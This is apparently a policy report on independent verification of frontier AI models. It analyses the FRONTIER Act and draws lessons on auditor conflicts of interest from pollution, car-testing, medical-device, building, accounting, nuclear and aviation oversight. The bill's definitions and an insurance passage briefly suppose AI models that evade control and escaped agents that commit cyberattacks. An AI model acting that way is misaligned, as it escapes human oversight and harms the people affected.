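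Verifiers would judge a developer only on whether its safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a crime such as a cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Information that people could already find from sources other than AI models does not count. This exclusion is similar to Hadfield's comparison with existing non-AI tools.

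The benchmark could be permissive. Suppose a hypothetical model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 9%.

Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would save $5 billion on average, fifty times its cost, but the benchmark does not require it because the model has already passed. The "reasonably practicable" test in Britain's offshore safety cases probably would require it.

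The benchmark has other problems:

- **The benefits and the risks fall on different people.** A regulator also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a medicine, but the patient who runs the risk is usually the one who hopes to get better. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would have had little to gain from the model.
- **It compares the model with nothing.** If a safer version will be ready in three months, the public loses three months of benefits by waiting, not the whole $100 billion.
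- **It counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic harm.** Everyday harms such as fraud do not reduce the total.
- **Developers know most about the benefits.** A verifier with expertise in biological weapons may have no good way to challenge a company's forecast of how much its model will speed up medical research.

The benchmark has some merit, because a rule that allowed no risk at all would stop every frontier model, including ones that might save many lives. Congress would also be deciding that benefits can justify some risk of catastrophe, which would answer part of the political question that Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to answer.

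But Congress would leave verifiers to estimate a model's benefits and harms. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they value its benefits differently, and a developer could hire the more lenient one, so the benchmark is too vague to stop verifiers from competing on leniency. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, so the under secretary could reduce this problem by prescribing a common way to estimate benefits and harms, though requiring safeguards beyond the benchmark might lead to a lawsuit.

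### Recommendations and emergency orders

Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could recommend changes but could not fine a developer. If the verifier found a serious fault that was not an imminent danger, the developer could meet its duty to reply by saying that it intended to do nothing. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether this means action by developers or by verifiers.

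Fines apply to other failures, such as not hiring a verifier or refusing it access to records. They can reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That would be about a fifth of the average yearly revenue of a company that had just entered the top tier, and it is much more than SB 53 allows.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to object and fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding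 that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders would supply the top of the enforcement pyramid, which state laws lack. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds, whereas ARI's own proposal would require officials to go to court after 72 hours. Forty-five days is a long time for a company to lose its main product on one official's preliminary judgment, but a judge would be very unlikely to work out in three days whether a frontier model was dangerous.

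The bill would also forbid the president and every federal agency from using any other means to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If ARI is right about how the Trump administration blocks releases now, this ban would benefit developers considerably. An administration could still get around it by giving a different reason for a restriction.

The Secretary's power to halt a model depends heavily on how the word "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, any material chance of disaster that exists today is imminent, even if the disaster is very unlikely to happen this year. The Secretary could use that reading to halt almost any powerful model, or could take the word in its ordinary sense and wait.

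### What a verifier has to lose

The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if they found that its plan was misleading, that it had materially failed to follow the plan, that it had lost its independence, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. They would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified was not safe enough, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make.

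This resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, and it also gives verifiers a reason to report faults in writing. They might recommend every fix they can think of, which would protect their licences but make it hard to tell which faults are serious.

The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check whether an earlier finding holds up, and a rival verifier could do the work. This may be the most useful power in this part of the bill, because catastrophes are too rare to reveal what verifiers miss. However, the under secretary is never required to use it.

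Victims could do little to make up for weak supervision by suing. Ball's proposal would protect developers from some lawsuits, while the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from nearly all of them. After a catastrophe involving a model that a licensed verifier had assessed, people could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier whose carelessness let through a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage would therefore owe nothing. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies.

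Some protection is reasonable, because no verifier could pay the damages from a catastrophe and few people would start one if a single mistake could ruin them. A cap on damages would have addressed that concern while still making a careless verifier risk money as well as its licence.

### If officials do nothing

The text of the FRONTIER Act assigns tasks clearly, but it sets no deadline for the most urgent one, the Secretary's decision on how to respond to an imminent danger. A verifier must refer the danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier would then have done its duty, and the developer could keep using the model until told otherwise. SB 813 leaves a larger gap because it gives nobody the job of assessing any particular model.

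Under the federal bill, developers would publish redacted reports, and the Secretary would send Congress every emergency order within three days. But the Secretary would not have to tell Congress about referrals that led to no order, which is where disclosure matters most. State attorneys general could learn of them by signing up to receive verifiers' reports and referrals.

Those attorneys general may be the bill's best protection if the federal government loses interest. They could sue developers for the same daily fines, and one from the opposing party might want to show that Washington had neglected its job. But they could not issue an emergency order or revoke a licence, and if the federal government had already sued over a violation, a state would have to wait for that case to end before bringing its own. A half-hearted federal lawsuit could therefore delay a serious state one. No one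 would penalise an under secretary who approved weak verifiers or never checked their work.

### The dispute over state law

Most of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The July bill started as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. It would also have required licensed auditors for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a much lower threshold than the July bill's.

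Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, criticised its treatment of state law. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The July version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision is aimed at. SB 813 would probably survive, because it places no obligations on developers.

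This won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft but now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", though she still wanted improvements. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Under the bill, an employee could confidentially report a serious incident, as any member of the public could, but would have no confidential way to report a developer that was quietly ignoring its framework.

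In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026) for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates.

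On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so Trahan may go ahead without him.

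A federal minimum would suit the states but deny industry much of what it hoped to gain. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center instead wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law was stricter than the federal one, which is easy when comparing fines but hard when, for example, one law requires more frequent audits and the other more thorough ones.

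Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump could also veto the bill. A version that Obernolte and other Republicans could vote for would therefore have a better chance, even if it gave the states less.

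## Who chooses and pays the private checker

The FRONTIER Act would have each of the largest AI developers hire its own verifier. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Companies already choose and pay their own checkers in pollution control, car testing, medical devices, construction and accounting, so there is some evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters and what reduces it.

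### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit. The plant traditionally chose and paid the auditor, though the system had safeguards on paper. The board recertified auditors every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

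Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 randomly chosen plants kept the old system, while the other 233 had a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
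2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

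Under the old system, auditors often filed false reports. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from their boilers, most of them only just, but back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

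Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some still cheated, as auditors reported 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14% in that range.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that Duflo helped to found, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on the most extreme readings, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

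The dirtiest plants probably reacted because they were the most likely to be punished. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. Honest audits are unlikely to change a company's behaviour unless the state acts on bad results.

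### What made the auditors more honest

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues do have weaker evidence that accuracy pay helped. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old system, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

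Several audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that could not sack them. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. It is also a reason not to rely mainly on vetting applicants to get honest AI verifiers.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors got a higher fee without back-checks, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

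Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. Software now picks the auditor without input from officials or auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret for AI. Two people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and a second evaluator could likewise repeat a verifier's tests on an AI model if the developer kept an unaltered copy. Repeating the tests would show whether the verifier had reported the results honestly, but would show much less about whether they were the right tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Two careful evaluators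 could also get different results because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might both run only the obvious tests.

### Car testers who compete for customers

Gujarat's auditors competed on price, which encouraged them to skip the work. In New York State, officials set the price of a vehicle emissions test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the private garages that run the tests have to attract customers in other ways.

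*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in a garage's pass rate, or 0.09 after accounting for the car's model, age and mileage, the district and the year. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival made about three times as much difference as the average one.

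These figures alone do not prove that garages cheated, because garages with many neighbours might see better-kept cars, but several comparisons by Bennett and colleagues make that explanation less likely. Nearby rivals did not raise the pass rate at stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of cities and power companies, which had no customers to lose. Rivals raised the pass rate for cars from 2000 or earlier, whose test was easier to manipulate, but hardly at all for newer ones. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, got no extra leniency. New garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

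The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. That was under 2% of stations, so a garage could reasonably expect to get away with passing a few cars that should have failed.

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market relies on competition between private regulators to make safety cheaper, but customers who dislike strict testing will also reward leniency, even if the government fixes the price. Having only a few competitors may not prevent this. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond-rating market.

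### Breast implants with a European certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled breast implants with a silicone gel it had no approval to use. To sell the implants in the EU, it needed a certificate from a *notified body*, a private organisation that a national government authorises to check manufacturers. The manufacturer appoints this body, according to the headnote to *Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

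PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. About 30,000 French women received the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed.

PIP's accounts showed that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none at all in 2004. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP had not hidden these purchases in the accounts that auditors could see, and that the figures could justify an unannounced visit. In a second case on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) cited a lower court's finding that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004, more than five years before the fraud ended.

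TÜV Rheinland considers itself a victim. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says that PIP systematically hid the evidence and that TÜV's role was to verify procedures, not to test the finished implants. The criminal courts found PIP and its managers guilty of defrauding TÜV.

EU law at the time also required little of certifiers. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that they had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains.

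French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. The Cour d'appel in Aix-en-Provence (2021) held that unannounced checks would necessarily have exposed the fraud. It ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000 in a case involving more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the cases to Lyon. TÜV stressed that the rulings had been overturned, while *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, stressed that the court had confirmed TÜV's failure to exercise proper control and vigilance. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two rulings in 2024 again held that a certifier could be liable for not making such inspections.

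The TÜV case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat case that payment corrupts checkers. TÜV may have been careless, or content to do only what the law required. But a certifier has little reason to make unannounced inspections that the law doesn't require when the client can replace it. Manufacturers still choose their certifiers, although CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* reports that the European Commission introduced measures in September 2013 that called for unannounced inspections and sample checks, along with rules on conflicts of interest.

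An AI verifier could make a check like the one TÜV missed by comparing a developer's computing bills with its declared training runs. If the bills were much larger than those runs could explain, the developer might have an undisclosed model. The verifier would need access to the bills and a duty to make the comparison.

### Building inspectors and the Grenfell Tower fire

For decades, builders in England could choose between the local council's inspectors and those of a private firm. The public inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, examined how this choice had affected building inspection.

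In its final report of September 2024, the inquiry criticised the National House Building Council, a large private provider of inspections, for being unwilling to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation in the outer walls of tall buildings. The inquiry concluded that the conflict between commercial interests and regulatory duties prevented this kind of system from serving the public properly.

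The British Board of Agrément, a private body that certified the cladding used on Grenfell Tower, had a similar conflict. The inquiry found that the board had not reconciled its need to attract and keep customers with the rigour its work demanded. Like TÜV, the board was a poor checker but was also deceived by the manufacturer, which withheld damaging test results.

However, the council's own building control department, not a private inspector, approved the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, and the inquiry found serious failings in its work too. Council departments competed with private inspectors for business, so they faced some of the same commercial pressure, but this probably does not explain all of the failings. A public employee with too many buildings to inspect can also miss a dangerous one. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial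 interest should perform building control.

### Reputation and the reform of American auditing

The main argument for letting companies choose their checker is that a checker's business depends on its credibility. If people learn that it approves everything, its approval becomes worthless and clients stop paying for it. Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to matter more in markets with few checkers, as the market for frontier AI would be.

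The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts. The collapse damaged Andersen's reputation so badly that it lost most of its clients and stopped auditing public companies within a year. But the risk of such damage had not led Andersen to stop Enron in time. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

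The big credit rating agencies also had a lot of reputation to lose before the 2008 financial crisis, but they still gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

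Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must make the choice, not the managers whose accounts are under review. The Act stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and limited how long the same partner could lead an audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Three former heads of the commission wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but this did not become law.

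Two studies provide reasonable evidence that the inspections helped. Because some countries refused to let American inspectors in, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

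The reform also seems to have removed some bad auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that around 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act and were generally of lower quality than those that stayed.

This is the best evidence against the view that companies must never choose their own checkers. A well-funded body with the power to inspect and ban auditors appears to have improved audits while still letting companies choose them. But the board's inspectors still found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

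Auditors also have an incentive to find out which work the inspectors will review, and a back-check is much less useful if they do. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used confidential information from the board to learn which audits it would inspect, then went back over the paperwork for those audits.

Public oversight of AI verifiers would be harder than oversight of financial auditors. Financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop, so an inspector can say exactly what an auditor missed. The accounting board can also compare thousands of audits. An official inspecting a handful of frontier AI verifiers would often have to judge whether their methods were any good, with few other cases to learn from.

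### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have started to offer evaluators closer access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside a company could see much of what Hadfield says outsiders miss. But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of what is safe. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Evaluators would also depend on the company to let them stay, unless someone else chose them and set how long they served.

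METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has tried to avoid a financial conflict of interest by relying on donations and declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has, however, accepted free access to models and credits for using them. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme.

METR does not lose a fee if it annoys a developer, but it could lose access. An evaluator that cannot test the next model has little to offer its donors or the public, so the prospect of losing access can influence it much as the prospect of losing a fee would. Donors may also have their own views about AI, but they are not the ones who want to release the model. The EU's code addresses the access problem better than a pledge does, because it forbids signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators for what they publish.

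Donations may not be enough if the law starts requiring regular audits of every large developer. Britain's technology department estimated in 2024 that 524 companies in the country sold some form of AI assurance, or services for checking AI systems, but only 84 specialised in it. Most of that work concerns ordinary business software. Far fewer organisations can tell whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon.

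### How each remedy would change the verifier's incentives

Made-up figures illustrate how large the temptation to file a false report could be. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the verifier $12.5 million on average. If the government detects only one false report in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million to make honesty more profitable. Many verifiers would go bankrupt before paying that much.

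Back-checks that caught half of all false reports would cut the necessary penalty to $25 million. Assigning the verifier at random and paying a fixed fee would remove most of the $12.5 million incentive to report falsely. The main proposals differ in which part of this calculation they change.

| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays it? | What could it lose by being lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer hires a verifier** | The developer | The developer | Its reputation or licence, if someone finds out |
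| **State assignment** | A public body | The developer, at a fixed fee | Its licence and future assignments, if someone finds out |
| **Pooled fees alone** | The developer | A common fund | Its reputation or licence, if someone finds out |
| **Federal clearinghouse** | The clearinghouse | A fund from participating companies | Its accreditation and future assignments, if someone finds out |
| **Mandatory insurance** | The developer, when it picks an insurer | The developer, through its premium | Its own money, if it has to pay a claim |

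When the state assigns the checker, the developer loses the power to reward leniency. England has gone further for tall residential buildings. Since October 2023 a public regulator has handled their building control, so property developers can no longer pick an inspector.

The biggest difficulty with state assignment for AI is that there may be too few suitable verifiers. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, and they all measured a standard list of pollutants. If only two organisations can assess the risk of biological weapons, random assignment can only choose between those two, and both will know whom they are likely to assess next. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a verifier needs time to learn about a client, but a verifier that stays for years may grow too close to the client. Officials could also abuse any discretion over assignments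 by sending a hostile verifier to a company the government disliked.

Pooled fees stop a developer from haggling over the price or withholding payment for an unfavorable report. But pooling alone leaves the developer free to choose the most lenient verifier. Fixed prices did not stop New York's garages from competing on leniency. Someone also has to set the fee. Too low a fee would tempt verifiers to skip work, as Gujarat's auditors did, while too high a fee would make them more eager to please their clients.

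The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, use pooled industry fees to help new auditors enter the market, and decide who audits whom. If it worked, it could gradually solve the shortage of auditors that makes random assignment difficult. The memo's claim that AI safety still depends "entirely" on companies' own tests or the vendors they select is slightly too strong, because government bodies in the United States and Britain also test some models.

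The clearinghouse's most serious weakness is that paying its fees would be voluntary. The least careful developer could stay out, and a large contributor could threaten to leave if it disliked its audits. Six companies paying into one fund would each have less influence over an auditor than a single client does, but together they might have a lot of influence over the clearinghouse. Congress could fix this by making the fees compulsory, as it did with the fees that public companies and brokers pay to the accounting board.

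Political interference is also a risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to preserve a meaningful role for those agencies in overseeing private auditors. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president who controlled it could influence which auditor checked which company.

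Mandatory insurance would give the checker a financial stake in being right. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that verifiers chosen by developers have the wrong incentives, and that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that overlooked a dangerous flaw might have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse to cover a reckless company. American boiler insurers have inspected their customers' boilers since the 1860s for much the same reason.

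An insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the limit of its policy. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save society $500 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and an insurer that needed customers might set its premium too low. The proposal is much more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as cyberattacks by escaped agents, where the insurer would bear most of the cost and learn from each claim.

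A shared fund could extend the incentive to larger disasters. American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a reason to care how carefully insurers inspected its competitors. Cover of that size would still fall well short of the cost of a $100 billion disaster.

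## Industry bodies and company staff under a public supervisor

American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents and also inspect one another's plants. Aircraft makers and stockbrokers likewise do much of the checking in their own industries. A federal agency supervises the work in each of the three industries, and their records give some idea of how much an agency still has to know and do when industry checks itself.

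### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year, and every company that runs an American nuclear plant has joined it.

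About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members are engineers and managers on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches people work as well as reading documents, and INPO then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how every company had scored, so those whose plants did badly had to watch their results presented in front of their peers.

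A poor score can also raise a plant's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He thinks the companies founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise that federal law had turned them into one another's insurers. That is probably part of the reason, but they also had cause to fear that one more accident would turn the public against every reactor in the country.

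The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared fate. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, described safety practices before the accident as appalling, and credited INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

INPO achieved this with help from the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For years INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The plant stayed shut for two years, which presumably made other companies take INPO's criticism more seriously.

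The industry's record improved a great deal. A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of their maximum.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was changing its own rules at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* partly credits those federal reforms. Plants kept improving in the 1990s, when, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a Republican Congress targeted nuclear regulation. This is mild evidence that something besides the NRC contributed, though not necessarily INPO. States were opening their electricity markets to competition in those years, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies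 that earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not worsen after these sales and seemed to improve on some measures.

A nuclear operator also loses money whenever a fault stops the reactor, so a much larger share of its safety work pays for itself than of an AI developer's.

The NRC kept its own experts. It had about 2,800 staff in 2024 and bases at least two inspectors at each plant. But this expertise did not always lead to action. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring industry and found that some "high priority" safety issues had been unresolved for nearly 20 years.

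The most alarming failure since then was at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed the hole as it grew. NRC staff had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to spare the owner the expense.

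Outsiders are unlikely to catch such a lapse through INPO, which keeps its evaluations secret so that plant staff will speak openly. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. But the NRC's inspectors can read INPO's findings at the plants, and the NRC publishes its own inspection reports. This secrecy is therefore tolerable only if the NRC's inspectors are good.

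### Boeing staff who certified Boeing's aircraft

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' own engineers certify on the agency's behalf that a design meets the safety rules, a practice called *delegated certification*. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

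The FAA used to appoint these engineers and deal with them directly. Under a newer system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them in its own unit. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them.

The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led software known as MCAS to push the plane's nose down again and again until the pilots lost control. Investigations by a House of Representatives committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities established how the software had got through certification:

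- **2012:** In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that some of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the agency.
- **2013:** Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed.
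- **March 2016:** Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. It could now move the tail's stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The same month, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.
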